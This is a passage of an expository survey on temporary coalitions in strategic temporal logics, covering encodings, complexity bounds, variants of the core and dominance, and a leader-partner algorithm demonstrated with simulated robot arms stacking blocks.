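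A profile also does not describe how partners reach an agreement. Research on announcements is relevant to that step. In *Coalitions and Announcements* (2008), Ågotnes and van Ditmarsch study what groups can bring about by making public announcements. Guelev connected announcements with temporary coalitions in a 2023 conference paper.

The marks also make it possible to mix permanent and temporary coalitions. Guelev adapts an extension of ATL with strategy contexts, in which some players keep to strategies they already have. The formula

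$$\langle\langle C\rangle\rangle\big(\Box\bigcirc\,\tilde s_D\Rightarrow\varphi\big)$$

states that a permanent coalition $C$ can secure $\varphi$ as long as the players in another group $D$ do their part in the profile $s$. For instance, take the version of the profile in which everyone acts alone. Player 1 can secure a crossing as long as players 2 and 3 do their part.

This formula can be vacuously true when $D$ contains some but not all members of a coalition. In the original profile, player 2 is allied with player 1 at the gate, so no child of the root satisfies $\tilde s_{\{2,3\}}$. The condition before the arrow then fails in every play, so the formula is true for any goal, even an impossible one.

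### Why a computer can answer these questions

After each history there are eight possible joint moves and five possible coalition structures, which makes 40 combinations. A two-step profile specifies one combination for the root and one for each of its eight children, so even this small game has $40^9$ two-step profiles, or about 262 trillion. If the number of steps is unlimited, there are infinitely many profiles, so a computer can't try them all.

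The infinite tree can be described finitely because it comes from a finite game and therefore repeats itself. Storing the latest joint move in each state is enough to preserve information about moves. Guelev (2026) calculates in *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* that the enlarged game has $1+|W|\prod_i|Act_i|$ states, which comes to 25 for the gate and bridge. Unfolding these states produces a tree with all the information the encoding needs.

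Tim French proved in 2001 that QCTL\* is decidable on such trees, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer. The standard procedures use tree automata, finite machines that read an infinite tree and accept or reject it. An automaton can handle "there is a marking" by guessing the marks as it reads. Handling "every marking" requires converting the automaton, which can make it exponentially larger.

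Laroussinie and Markey show that the time needed depends on how many times a formula alternates between "there is a marking" and "for every marking". Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind form a single block. With $k$ blocks in front of a CTL\* formula, the worst case takes time that is exponential $k+1$ times over. Their results give the following upper limits for profiles with temporary coalitions.

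| Question | Blocks | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does this profile enable player 1 to cross? | 0 | polynomial space |
| Does any profile enable player 1 to cross? | 1 | doubly exponential time |
| Is there a profile that compares well with every other profile? | 2 | triply exponential time |

The first row assumes a profile with a finite description, like the three-line table for the gate and bridge. Polynomial space means the memory required grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The problems in the other two rows are far harder. For an input of size 3, $2^{2^3}$ is 256, but $2^{2^{2^3}}$ is about $10^{77}$. If a formula can have any number of blocks, no fixed number of stacked exponentials can bound the computation needed.

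Much of this complexity comes from letting strategies depend on the past. Laroussinie and Markey also consider putting marks on the original finite graph instead of the tree, so that a state has the same marks on every visit. These marks can represent strategies without memory, and checking any QCTL\* formula then takes only polynomial space. But players can't end an alliance because of an earlier event unless that event is encoded in the state.

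Adding players makes the formulas longer but doesn't add blocks, since all the variables for one profile belong to the same block. With one variable per subset, ten players require 1,024 variables, still far fewer than the 115,975 required with one per coalition structure.

For ordinary strategies without coalition structures, Guelev's 2026 encoding uses one variable per player, whereas an earlier translation used one per action. Three players with ten actions each need three variables instead of 30, although the game must first be enlarged to store the latest moves. If a formula never treats the members of a coalition separately, one variable is enough for the whole coalition.

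A similar saving looks possible for temporary coalitions. One could use one variable per player, marking whether she did her part, and one per pair, marking whether the two were allied. Ten players would then need 10 + 45 = 55 variables instead of 1,024. "Player $i$'s coalition did its part" would become "player $i$ did her part, and so did everyone allied with her". This would shorten the formulas but leave the number of blocks unchanged.

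These procedures are general-purpose, and Guelev doesn't claim they are the fastest for any particular question. Specialised algorithms do better for Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only her own strategy.

Decidability here also applies only to checking whether a statement is true in a given game. The formulas mention particular players and actions, so the procedure can't determine whether some game exists in which a statement is true. Laroussinie and Markey report that this broader problem is undecidable for strategy logic and for ATL with strategy contexts.

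### Other logics in which coalitions vary

Guelev's profiles vary the coalitions over time, while *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (Enqvist and Goranko, 2020) varies them within a single plan. Its operator assigns a goal to each possible coalition. The resulting formula is true if there is one strategy profile for all the players in which each coalition's part secures that coalition's goal, whatever everyone else does.

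The coalitions in such an assignment may overlap. At the gate, one can assign "reach the bridge" to players 1 and 2 and "reach the far side" to all three. A profile in which everyone always pushes achieves both goals. In *Temporal logic for coalitional goal assignments*, Goranko (2024) uses the operator to ask how players can pursue a collective goal while protecting their own interests. For example, a pair can have a joint goal while each member has another goal that she can secure even if her partner doesn't cooperate.

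A coalition structure couldn't represent this situation because it places each player in only one coalition at a time. A goal assignment covers the rest of the play and describes what different groups could guarantee under one plan, but it doesn't record who is actually allied with whom at each step. A strategy profile with temporary coalitions includes that record.

A user who checks an ATL formula normally has to list the coalition's members beforehand, but may not know which coalition to ask about. *Coalition Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, lets the user describe the coalition by its size and by how the players may be grouped. In *How to Find Good Coalitions to Achieve Strategic Objectives*, Ferrando and Malvone (2023) add this facility to MCMAS, an existing program for checking ATL formulas.

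For the gate, a search among pairs would find that only players 1 and 2 can force their way to the bridge. A search for a fixed coalition that can reach the far side would return only the full set of three players. Finding that player 1 can cross with one ally at a time requires letting the coalition change at the bridge.

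## What do the core and dominant strategies become when coalitions are temporary?

A strategy profile with temporary coalitions specifies everyone's moves and alliances after every history, but its definition doesn't ensure that the players would want to follow it. Guelev therefore restates two standard tests, the core and dominant strategies, for such profiles. These versions are meant to illustrate what the language can express, and Guelev doesn't claim they are the only ways to extend the two concepts.

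### A core without blocking

In this version, a profile $r$ belongs to the core if every player prefers its outcome to whatever any alternative profile $s$ would bring about. If $\theta_*$ describes the outcome of $r$, the condition is that for every $s$,

$$\forall(\Box\bigcirc\tilde r_N\Rightarrow\theta_*)\ \wedge\ \bigwedge_{\theta_\circ}\Big(\forall(\Box\bigcirc\tilde s_N\Rightarrow\theta_\circ)\ \Rightarrow\ \bigwedge_{i\in N}\,[\theta_\circ\wedge\neg\theta_*]<_i[\theta_*]\Big).$$

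The part before the large conjunction means that the play satisfies $\theta_*$ if everyone follows $r$. In the rest, $\theta_\circ$ ranges over descriptions that assign a play to one preference class for each player. If the play satisfies $\theta_\circ$ when everyone follows $s$, every player must prefer $\theta_*$ to $\theta_\circ$. The term $\neg\theta_*$ excludes plays that also satisfy $\theta_*$.

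Suppose two players planning a holiday each name the sea or the mountains. If both name the sea, they go there, which is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, written (3, 1). If both name the mountains, they go there, which is worth (1, 3). If they name different places, they stay at home and get (0, 0).

Both trips are in the usual core. When the plan is the sea, player 1 already has her favourite, player 2 acting alone can only change the plan to a holiday at home, and no other outcome is better for both. The same holds for the mountains with the roles swapped.

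Neither trip passes the new test. If $r$ is the trip to the sea, player 2 would have to prefer it to the trip to the mountains, and she doesn't. The trip to the mountains fails because of player 1, and staying at home fails because of both players, so the new core is empty.

The coalition structure makes no difference to this formula. It appears in it only through $\tilde r_N$ and $\tilde s_N$, which are true when all the players have followed the profile, whether as one coalition or separately. If we rewrite the trip to the sea so that each player acts alone, the answer stays the same.

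The formula also doesn't depend on what each coalition could do by itself, which is its main difference from the usual core, where no coalition has the power to block the outcome. It only requires one outcome to be best for everybody. No coalition would gain by blocking such an outcome, but an outcome that no coalition can block may still fail the condition. An outcome can also fail because of a tie, even if nobody prefers another. An outcome worth (3, 3) fails if another is worth (3, 2), since player 1 has no preference between them.

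The formula can also be read more loosely. Guelev introduces $\theta_*$ as a description of the plays that core profiles can lead to, and there may be several. If $\theta_*$ means "the sea or the mountains", it satisfies the formula, because the only other outcome is staying at home and both players prefer either trip to that. But "anything at all" also satisfies the formula in every game, because it leaves no other outcome to compare. We would have to require $\theta_*$ to be the smallest non-empty set that satisfies the formula. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that set contains all four outcomes, including mutual defection, which the two players would block as a pair.

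A version closer to blocking would compare $r$ only with the profiles that some coalition can produce by changing its own members' moves, and would require that at least one member of that coalition not gain. The language can probably express this, since a formula can refer to two profiles at once.

### Dominance with changing allies

An ordinary dominant strategy must serve a player well whatever everyone else does. With temporary coalitions, some of the others are her allies at any given step, so Guelev requires the outcome to be better for her whatever the non-members of her successive coalitions do.

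Write $G_i^s(\theta)$ for "profile $s$ enables player $i$ to achieve $\theta$", which means that $\theta$ comes about whenever $i$'s own coalition does its part at every step. Then $r$ is dominant for $i$ if, for every $s$,

$$\forall\Box\bigwedge_{C\ni i}(s_C\Leftrightarrow r_C)\ \ \vee\ \ \bigwedge_{\theta'}\Big(G_i^s(\theta')\Rightarrow\bigvee_{\theta''}\big([\theta']<_i[\theta'']\wedge G_i^r(\theta'')\big)\Big).$$

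Here $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ range over player $i$'s classes of plays. Either the two profiles give her the same coalitions and agendas throughout, or $r$ guarantees her something better than $s$ does.

The word "better" is too strong. If a player has any choice to make, we can alter what $r$ prescribes after a history that can't arise while her coalitions follow $r$. The altered profile guarantees her exactly what $r$ does, so $r$ isn't better than it, and no profile would ever be dominant for her. The examples below therefore use "at least as good" instead, as in the ordinary definition.

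In the earlier gate and drawbridge example, players 1 and 2 must both push to open the gate, and then players 1 and 3 must both push to lower the bridge. Here, all three players are assumed to care only about reaching the far side. The following profiles prescribe different alliances but the same moves, which get everyone across.

| Alliances | Passes the core condition? | Dominant for |
|---|---|---|
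| 1 with 2, then 1 with 3 | yes | player 1 |
| Everyone alone | yes | nobody |
| All three together | yes | all three players |

No outcome is better for these players than crossing, and an alliance of all three guarantees that each of them crosses. A profile is therefore dominant for exactly the players it enables to cross.

For a profile to be dominant for all players at once, the condition compares whole lists of guarantees. If $s$ guarantees $\theta'_i$ to each player $i$, then $r$ must guarantee each of them something better:

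$$\bigwedge_{\theta'}\Big(\bigwedge_{i\in N}G_i^s(\theta'_i)\ \Rightarrow\ \bigvee_{\theta''}\bigwedge_{i\in N}\big([\theta'_i]<_i[\theta''_i]\wedge G_i^r(\theta''_i)\big)\Big).$$

As before, there is an exception for an $s$ that coincides with $r$, and "better" should be "at least as good". No profile in the holiday example satisfies the condition, because a pact to go to the sea guarantees player 1 her 3 and a pact to go to the mountains guarantees player 2 her 3, but no profile can guarantee both.

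### Why would the allies join?

Guelev points out that the dominance condition does not require the players who join $i$ to have an interest in doing so. This omission matters even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players form a coalition whose agenda is that player 1 defects and player 2 cooperates. This profile guarantees player 1 her highest possible payoff, 6, so it is dominant for her, but player 2 gets 0 and could have had 1 by defecting.

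The same construction works in any game in which a player has a best play. A profile can put everyone in a single coalition that carries out that play, which is then certain to occur as long as the coalition follows the profile. So the condition for one player identifies what she would get if everyone else worked for her.

Guelev leaves room for a remedy by noting that a solution concept may include requirements on whether coalitions are viable. One such requirement is that no member can gain by leaving. Let $w(r,h)$ be the play that results from following $r$ after history $h$. For every history $h$ and every player $j$, we require

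$$w(r,h)\not<_j w(s,h)$$

for every $s$ that differs from $r$ only in how $j$ acts, and with whom she is allied, from $h$ on. Economists call a profile with this property a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The lopsided pact in the prisoner's dilemma fails because player 2 would leave and defect.

It matters that $j$ can change her behaviour permanently and not just for one step. Suppose player 1 keeps asking player 2 to help kill player 3, and will kill player 2 afterwards. Player 2 can save her life by refusing every time, whereas refusing once only postpones her death, and she may gain nothing from the delay if she ranks whole plays.

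This condition still covers only one player leaving at a time. Bella left Ann because she could move in with Carol, and a test for single players would not detect that. Ali and Liu's perfect coalitional equilibrium also covers groups leaving together.

### Coalitions that break away for good

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) defines a core for the same kind of game but lets coalitions last. It assumes that a mechanism outside the game makes agreements binding, so a breakaway group can commit to one joint strategy for the rest of the play.

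Each player $i$ has a single goal $\gamma_i$, written in linear temporal logic, and either wins or loses. A coalition has a beneficial deviation from a profile if all its members lose under that profile but have a joint strategy that makes them all win, whatever the other players do. The core consists of the profiles from which no coalition has a beneficial deviation.

Suppose that players 1 and 2 are the pair needed at both the gate and the bridge. Player 1 wants to reach the far side, but player 2 only wants to get as far as the bridge. If everyone rests forever, both lose. With a binding agreement to push twice, they can guarantee that both win, so resting forever is not in the core. Once they are on the bridge, though, player 2 has what she wants, and a one-step agreement wouldn't oblige her to push again.

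Since every member of a breakaway group must gain, the core can also include outcomes where one player loses because another has no reason to help. In an example by Gutierrez and colleagues, player 1 alone decides whether the game moves to state "up" or state "down", and wins in either case. Player 2 wins only in "up" and player 3 only in "down". Going to "up" is in the core even though players 1 and 3 could together guarantee that they both win, because player 3 can do nothing alone and player 1 gains nothing by helping.

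This core is never empty. To find a member, we start from any profile. If some coalition has a beneficial deviation, we fix its joint strategy for the rest of the game, so that its members win whatever the others do. If a coalition of the remaining losers has a beneficial deviation from the new profile, we fix its strategy too. The earlier coalition still wins, because its strategy works against every response. Each round adds at least one player to the guaranteed winners, so the process must end, and the final profile is in the core.

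The argument fixes coalitions' strategies for good, so it depends on the coalitions being permanent. It also depends on players having nothing to gain once they have won.

### Credible responses and the strong core

If a deviation must succeed against every response, it must succeed even against responses that nobody would want to make. Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose $a$ or $b$ once.

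| Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner | In the core? | In the strong core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | player 1 | yes | no |
| $a$ | $b$ | player 2 | yes | yes |
| $b$ | $a$ | nobody | yes | yes |
| $b$ | $b$ | nobody | yes | yes |

When both play $a$, player 2 would win by switching to $b$. Player 1 could prevent this by also playing $b$, and that is enough to keep the first row in the core. But player 1 would still lose, so she has no reason to switch.

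The strong core counts only credible responses, which Gutierrez and colleagues define as those under which every original winner still wins. A coalition of losers has a strong beneficial deviation if its members win both when the others carry on as before and against every credible response. Once player 2 has switched to $b$, player 1 can't win, so she has no credible response and the first row is not in the strong core.

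The last two rows remain in the strong core, although nobody wins in either. When player 1 plays $b$ and player 2 plays $a$, player 1 could switch to $a$ and win, but player 2 could then respond with $b$ and win instead. This response counts as credible because there are no original winners to protect. The strong core therefore excludes the only outcome in which player 1 wins and includes two that are no better for anyone. Gutierrez and colleagues don't claim that the definition is always appropriate. Another definition, the γ-core, assumes that the players left behind split up and each respond in their own interest.

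With two or three players, the strong core always has a member. With four, it can be empty, as Gutierrez and colleagues show with a game that they found by an exhaustive computer search. Each of the four players chooses 0 or 1 once, and exactly two of them win. Part of the game forms a cycle:

| Choices of players 1 to 4 | Winners | Who then deviates |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 together: 2 switches to 1 and 4 stays at 1 |
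| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 2 and 4 | 1 switches to 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 and 4 | 2 switches to 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 2 and 3 | 1 switches to 0 |

The last switch leads back to the first row. At each step, the previous winners cannot both keep winning, so no response is credible and nothing deters the deviation. The other twelve combinations of choices also have strong beneficial deviations.

### When players care how much they get

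The ordinary core can also be empty once players have more than two levels of success. Gutierrez and colleagues consider games in which each state gives every player a number, and a player's payoff is her long-run average, or mean payoff. With one or two players the core always has a member. Their three-player counterexample begins in a state where everyone gets −1 per step. Each pair of players can force the game into a different final state:

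| Pair | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the plan is the first row, players 2 and 3 both gain by forcing the second. From the second, players 1 and 3 gain by forcing the third, and from the third, players 1 and 2 gain by forcing the first. This is the same circle as the roommates', except that a pair, once formed, would stay together forever. Making coalitions permanent does not remove the circle, because the players can see it before they choose which pair to form.

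The method of fixing each coalition's strategy in turn fails here because a player who gets 1 can still hope for 2. A better fallback would solve the problem. Gutierrez, Lin and colleagues (2023) show in *Characterising and Verifying the Core in Concurrent Multi-Player Mean-Payoff Games* that if everyone gets 1 in the initial state of such a game, staying there forever is in the core. This is because if any pair left that state, one member would gain but the other would still get 1.

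The example also shows that an outcome can be unstable without being wasteful. Each row is Pareto optimal, meaning no player can get more without another getting less, but none is in the core. The same paper proves that an outcome can also be in the core without being Pareto optimal.

Long-run averages also make it useful for partners to take turns. In another of that paper's examples, two robots start at a hub and must agree on which of two tasks to visit. One task earns a point for the first robot and the other earns a point for the second, and they return to the hub after each visit. If they alternate, each robot earns a point every four steps, an average of 1/4 per step. A permanent coalition can agree to alternate, but with one-step agreements, the robot that benefits first has no obligation to visit the other's task next.

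Numerical payoffs also make the core harder to express in logic. With win-or-lose goals, a group $L$ of losers has a beneficial deviation exactly when

$$\langle\langle L\rangle\rangle\bigwedge_{j\in L}\gamma_j$$

is true. This formula is the same for every profile in which the members of $L$ lose, so Gutierrez and colleagues can define the core in ATL\*, the fuller version of alternating-time temporal logic. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* shows that its own operator can express beneficial deviations too. With mean payoffs, the group has to beat what its members get under the current profile. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, explains that this blocks a direct translation, because the logic can compare payoffs with fixed numbers but can't refer to the payoffs of a profile it has just selected.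 Whether some less direct formula would work is an open question. Guelev's language can name the profile, but it assumes that each player distinguishes only finitely many classes of plays, and mean payoffs can take infinitely many values.

### The cost of checking

For win-or-lose goals and at least two players, Gutierrez and colleagues obtain these worst-case costs:

| Question | Core | Strong core |
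|---|---|---|
| Does a given deviation benefit the coalition? | polynomial space | polynomial space |
| Is a given profile stable? | doubly exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| Does some stable profile lead to a play with a given property? | doubly exponential time | at most triply exponential time |

Checking a given deviation is easiest because the coalition's strategy is already fixed, and it only remains to check whether the other players can spoil it. Checking stability requires a search through all the strategies of all the losing coalitions. For the strong core, a formula also has to express that every deviation has a credible response. Gutierrez and colleagues could not find an ATL\* formula for this and used strategy logic instead.

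The upper limit on computation is the same for the strong core as for finding a dominant profile with temporary coalitions by the general method, but neither problem is known to require that much computation.

Mean payoffs can be easier to handle. If a given profile uses no memory, checking whether some coalition can profitably deviate from it is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. If strategies may use any finite amount of memory and the current payoffs are given, the problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy. A program can guess a coalition and the higher payoffs it might secure, but confirming that the other players can't prevent those payoffs is also a hard problem.

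### A new coalitional game at every step

*Temporal Qualitative Coalitional Games* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2006) lets coalitions change by having the players face a new coalitional game at each moment. In each game, a coalition has a list of choices, and each choice is a set of goals that the coalition would achieve. A player is satisfied if the chosen set includes at least one of her goals. The players stay the same over time, but their goals and the coalitions' choices can change.

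The basic concepts apply to one moment. A coalition is successful if it has a choice that satisfies all its members. It is stable if it is successful and no smaller coalition within it is. Adding temporal operators produces four versions of each concept, such as these for success:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\Diamond\,\text{succ}(C)$ | $C$ can succeed at some time |
| $\Box\Diamond\,\text{succ}(C)$ | $C$ can succeed again and again, without end |
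| $\Diamond\Box\,\text{succ}(C)$ | from some time on, $C$ can always succeed |
| $\Box\,\text{succ}(C)$ | $C$ can always succeed |

In an example by Ågotnes and colleagues, two clients share a web service. Client 1 needs to write at every fifth step and client 2 at every third step. At other times, each is satisfied with either reading or writing. To protect its data, the service must either let both clients read or let exactly one of them write.

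Suppose any coalition containing the service has all the service's choices. At steps that are not multiples of 3 or 5, the service can let both clients read, which satisfies all three players. At the other steps, at least one client has to write, and the service must leave one client unsatisfied. The coalition of all three can therefore succeed at eight of every fifteen steps. It satisfies the first two formulas in the table but not the last two.

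From one player's point of view, it may not matter which coalition is stable as long as she could belong to it. Ågotnes and colleagues express this as

$$\Box\bigvee_{C\ni i}\text{stable}(C),$$

which means that at every moment some stable coalition includes player $i$. It need not be the same one each time. Suppose Ann, Bella and Carol each want only to have a roommate and don't care which. Every pair is then successful, and nobody succeeds alone, so every pair is stable every month. The formula is true for all three women, yet one of them always ends up without a roommate. It tells each of them that a stable coalition with her in it is possible, but not that it will form.

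Stability in this sense also requires the members to need each other. The web service can protect its data without help, so no larger coalition that includes it is stable. If the clients can't get access without the service, they never belong to a stable coalition, even at the steps when the service could satisfy everyone.

Some other concepts describe longer relationships. A "stable government" is a coalition that can always satisfy all the players, including those outside it. Two players depend on each other at a given moment if neither can be satisfied without the other's participation. In a weaker form of mutual dependence, every member of a coalition needs every other member at some point, but not necessarily at the same time. This would suit partners who take turns helping each other, although the logic cannot represent a promise to return a favour.

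The model is simple enough that a computer can determine, using polynomial space, whether any game satisfies a given formula. For ATL with strategy contexts, that question is undecidable. To stay this simple, the model assumes that what a coalition does at one step has no effect on later games, and that players make separate choices at each step instead of following a strategy. Ågotnes and colleagues suggest studying games that end. In such a game, a player who only needs to be satisfied once might stay in a coalition that does nothing for her until the final step, but she would have to look ahead to choose it.

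## How can a player work out whom to join next?

A player who needs different allies at different steps can plan backwards from the outcomes she wants. *Dynamic Coalitions in Games on Graphs with Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Yilmaz, Kulkarni and Topcu, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this for one player, the leader. Guelev's language can express that a suitable series of alliances exists, and the algorithm constructs one, though for a narrower class of games.

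Research on coalition formation usually takes the worth of each coalition as given, while methods for computing strategies usually take the coalitions as given. Neither approach works when coalitions change during the game. In the gate and drawbridge game, player 1 needs player 2 to open the gate and then player 3 to lower the bridge. Player 2 can't tell whether the first alliance is worth joining until she knows what the players will do at the bridge, which depends on who is allied with whom there. A player therefore has to choose partners and actions together.

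### A leader who picks her partners

In each round, the leader announces a coalition and the action each member will take. She can act alone or with one partner, and everyone else acts alone. The other players hear the announcement before they choose their own actions. The partner has to accept if the proposal guarantees her a result at least as good as the one she can guarantee on her own. Yilmaz and colleagues compare the leader to a restaurant manager who assigns some waiter robots to rearrange a table while the others keep delivering orders.

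The players share one list of goals, but each ranks the goals herself and may leave some unranked against each other. Every goal must be something that can be permanently achieved at some point in the play, such as "reach the far side". The method doesn't cover goals like "never perish", so it can't be applied to the three enemies who want to stay alive.

### Rank, value and admissible strategies

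The method first combines the game with an automaton that tracks progress towards each goal. Each state of this product game records where the players are and what they have achieved so far.

Each player then gives every state a rank. A state has rank 0 if she prefers no other state to it. If we set those states aside, the best of the remaining states have rank 1, and so on. Whenever she prefers one state to another, the preferred state has the lower rank. But if she can't compare some states, she may not prefer a state with a lower rank to one with a higher rank. Suppose she prefers $A$ to $B$ and can't compare $C$ with either. Then $A$ and $C$ have rank 0 and $B$ has rank 1, although she doesn't prefer $C$ to $B$.

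The value of a state $v$ for player $i$ is the best rank she can guarantee from there without anybody's help:

$$\text{Val}_i(v)=\min_{\pi_i}\ \max_{\pi_{-i}}\ \text{Rank}_i(\text{play from } v),$$

where $\pi_i$ is her strategy and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's. To compute it, we take all states of rank 0 and find every state from which she can force a visit to one of them. Those states have value 0. We then do the same for rank 1 or better, and continue until every state has a value. This calculation adapts a two-player method from *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*.

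If all three players at the gate want only to cross, the far side has rank 0 for each of them and the gate and bridge have rank 1. Nobody can force a crossing alone, so every player's value is 1 at both the gate and the bridge.

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy strictly dominates it. Yilmaz and colleagues say that one strategy strictly dominates another if each of its worst outcomes is better than some worst outcome of the other. A strategy that achieves a player's value is always admissible, because any strategy that dominated it would guarantee her a better rank, and no strategy can do that. *Nash Equilibrium in Games on Graphs with Incomplete Preferences* (2024) uses the term "maximal sure winning" for this kind of strategy, which secures the best goal a player can be certain of against an opponent.

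This definition is more permissive than the usual one in game theory, which rules out a strategy if another never does worse and sometimes does better. At the gate, player 1 could rest forever, which guarantees that nobody crosses, or push forever, which gives the others a chance to help. The usual definition rules out resting. Yilmaz and colleagues count both strategies as admissible because the worst outcome of each is that nobody crosses.

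### Working backwards

The algorithm looks for a plan that gives the leader rank 0. If there is none, it tries rank 1, then rank 2, and so on. For each target rank, it does the following:

1. Collect all the states that already give the leader the target rank or better.
2. Find the states from which she can force a move into this collection in one step, either alone or with one partner.
3. For each joint action with a partner, compare the partner's value in the current state with the worst rank she could end up with if she agrees. Discard the action if agreeing could leave her worse off.
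4. Work out the best replies of the players outside the coalition, and record the rank that each player can count on from this state.
5. Add the state to the collection if the leader still has at least one usable action there.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there is nothing to add. If the collection now includes the starting state, the plan is complete.

The search always succeeds in the end, because every state meets the worst target rank.

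At the gate, player 1 is the leader and the target is rank 0. The collection starts with the far side. Player 1 can force a move there from the bridge if player 3 also pushes. Player 3 can guarantee only rank 1 by acting alone but would get rank 0 by agreeing, so the algorithm keeps this action and adds the bridge to the collection. Player 1 can force a move from the gate to the bridge if player 2 also pushes. Player 2 can count on rank 0 from the bridge because the algorithm has already found that players 1 and 3 will lower it, so she agrees too and the plan is complete.

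Player 2 helps without any promise about the second step, relying on the leader's own wish to cross. The rank recorded for her in step 4 is the worst she would get from any of the leader's usable actions, so she doesn't need to know which one the leader will pick.

Now suppose player 3's only goal is to spend three steps in a row on the bridge. She can do this alone by resting, so her value on arrival is 0, and the algorithm discards any proposal for an immediate push. After three steps she has achieved her goal, and crossing doesn't undo that, so player 1 waits until then to ask for her help. Player 3 neither gains nor loses by pushing, and the model requires her to accept.

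Other models assume less willingness to help. In the game by Gutierrez and colleagues where player 1 wins by going either "up" or "down", nothing makes her go "down" to help player 3. In *Three-player Differential Game Logic* (2026), a coalition pursues only outcomes that meet all its members' goals. By contrast, the leader in Yilmaz and colleagues' model can also recruit a partner who has no interest in the leader's goal, as long as the partner's own guarantee gets no worse.

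### How long the search takes

For $N$ players, Yilmaz and colleagues give a worst-case running time of

$$O\Big(r_1^{\max}\,|V|\,\big(|A_1|+\sum_{j=2}^{N}|A_1||A_j|\big)\Big).$$

The factor $r_1^{\max}$ is the leader's worst rank, which limits how many targets the algorithm has to try. $|V|$ is the number of states in the product game. The bracket is the number of announcements the leader could make in a state, which is $|A_1|$ actions alone plus $|A_1||A_j|$ joint actions with each possible partner $j$.

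Limiting coalitions to two players keeps the bracket small. With ten players and two actions each, the leader has $2+9\times 4=38$ possible announcements. If she could invite any number of partners, she would have $2\times 3^9=39{,}366$.

The bound is polynomial in the size of the product game, but that game can be huge because, in the worst case, the automaton that tracks a goal grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goal's formula. The bound also leaves out part of the work in each state. To find the outsiders' best replies, the algorithm has to account for their joint moves, and eight outsiders with two actions each have 256 of them.

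### Three arms and four blocks

Yilmaz and colleagues demonstrate the method with three simulated robot arms and a table that has three locations for stacking blocks. Arm 1, the leader, can move only block B1. Arm 2 can move only B2, and arm 3 can move B3 and B4. At each step, an arm can pick up one of its blocks, put down the block it is holding, or do nothing. If several arms put blocks in the same location, arm 1 has priority, then arm 2, then arm 3.

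Three events matter:

- $e_1$: B1 is on B3, or B1 and B2 are in locations 2 and 3.
- $e_2$: two blocks are stacked in location 3.
- $e_3$: B4 is on top of B1.

The arms share three goals, which each of them sorts into two levels.

| Goal | Meaning | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\varphi_1$ | $e_1$ happens, and $e_2$ happens then or later | higher | higher | lower |
| $\varphi_2$ | $e_3$ happens, and $e_2$ does not happen before it | lower | higher | higher |
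| $\varphi_3$ | $e_3$ happens, and $e_2$ happens then or later | lower | lower | higher |

Rank 0 means that an arm has achieved at least one of its higher goals, rank 1 means that it has achieved only lower ones, and rank 3, the worst, means that it has achieved none. Every arm starts with a value of 3, so none can guarantee any goal alone. But once the leader can change partners, it can guarantee itself rank 0, and arms 2 and 3 can count on ranks 0 and 1.

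The experiment shows two ways for the leader to reach rank 0, one ending with B1 and B2 stacked in location 3 and the other with B1 and B4 stacked there.

| Step | Leader's ally | Stacking B1 and B2 | Leader's ally | Stacking B1 and B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arm 2 | They pick up B1 and B2 | arm 3 | They pick up B1 and B4 |
| 2 | arm 2 | They put the blocks down, producing $e_1$ | arm 3 | They put the blocks down, producing $e_1$ |
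| 3 | arm 3 | Arm 3 leaves its blocks alone while arms 1 and 2 pick up B1 and B2 again | arm 2 | Arm 2 leaves its block alone while arms 1 and 3 pick up B1 and B4 again |
| 4 | arm 2 | They stack B1 and B2, producing $e_2$ | arm 3 | They stack B4 on B1, producing $e_2$ and $e_3$ |
| Final ranks of arms 1, 2 and 3 | | 0, 0, 1 | | 0, 0, 0 |

The change of ally at step 3 makes each plan safe. To stack B1 and B2, the leader needs arm 2 to place a block at step 4. But if arm 3 picked up a block at step 3, it could drop that block in location 3 at step 4 and spoil the stack. The leader therefore allies with arm 3 for step 3 only, to keep it from picking anything up. When the plan is to stack B1 and B4, arm 2 could spoil the stack, so the leader allies with arm 2 at step 3 instead.

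The leader can't do this with a fixed partner. Yilmaz and colleagues report that a permanent alliance with arm 2 guarantees the leader only rank 3, because arm 3 remains free to interfere after step 2. Their evidence is the leader's value at that point, but that value is what the leader can guarantee alone, and they don't report a separate calculation for the pair. For a permanent alliance with arm 3, they say only that it can't guarantee $\varphi_1$, since arm 2 could interfere.

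Arm 3 agrees to keep still at step 3, although this leads to its lowest-ranked goal, $\varphi_1$, because it can guarantee nothing alone. If the leader stacked B1 and B4 instead, all three goals would be achieved, which is better for arm 3 and just as good for the leader. But arm 3 can't insist on that plan, because the acceptance test compares a proposal only with what the partner could guarantee alone. The algorithm doesn't favour that plan either, since it chooses a target using only the leader's rank.

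### Allies with opposed rankings

When the leader stacks B1 and B2, it allies with arm 2 in three steps out of four, as one might expect, since arm 2 also puts $\varphi_1$ on its higher level. But when it stacks B1 and B4, it allies with arm 3 in three steps out of four, even though arm 3's ranking is the reverse of its own. Yilmaz and colleagues conclude that similar preferences don't always encourage cooperation and that conflicting ones don't always lead to hostility.

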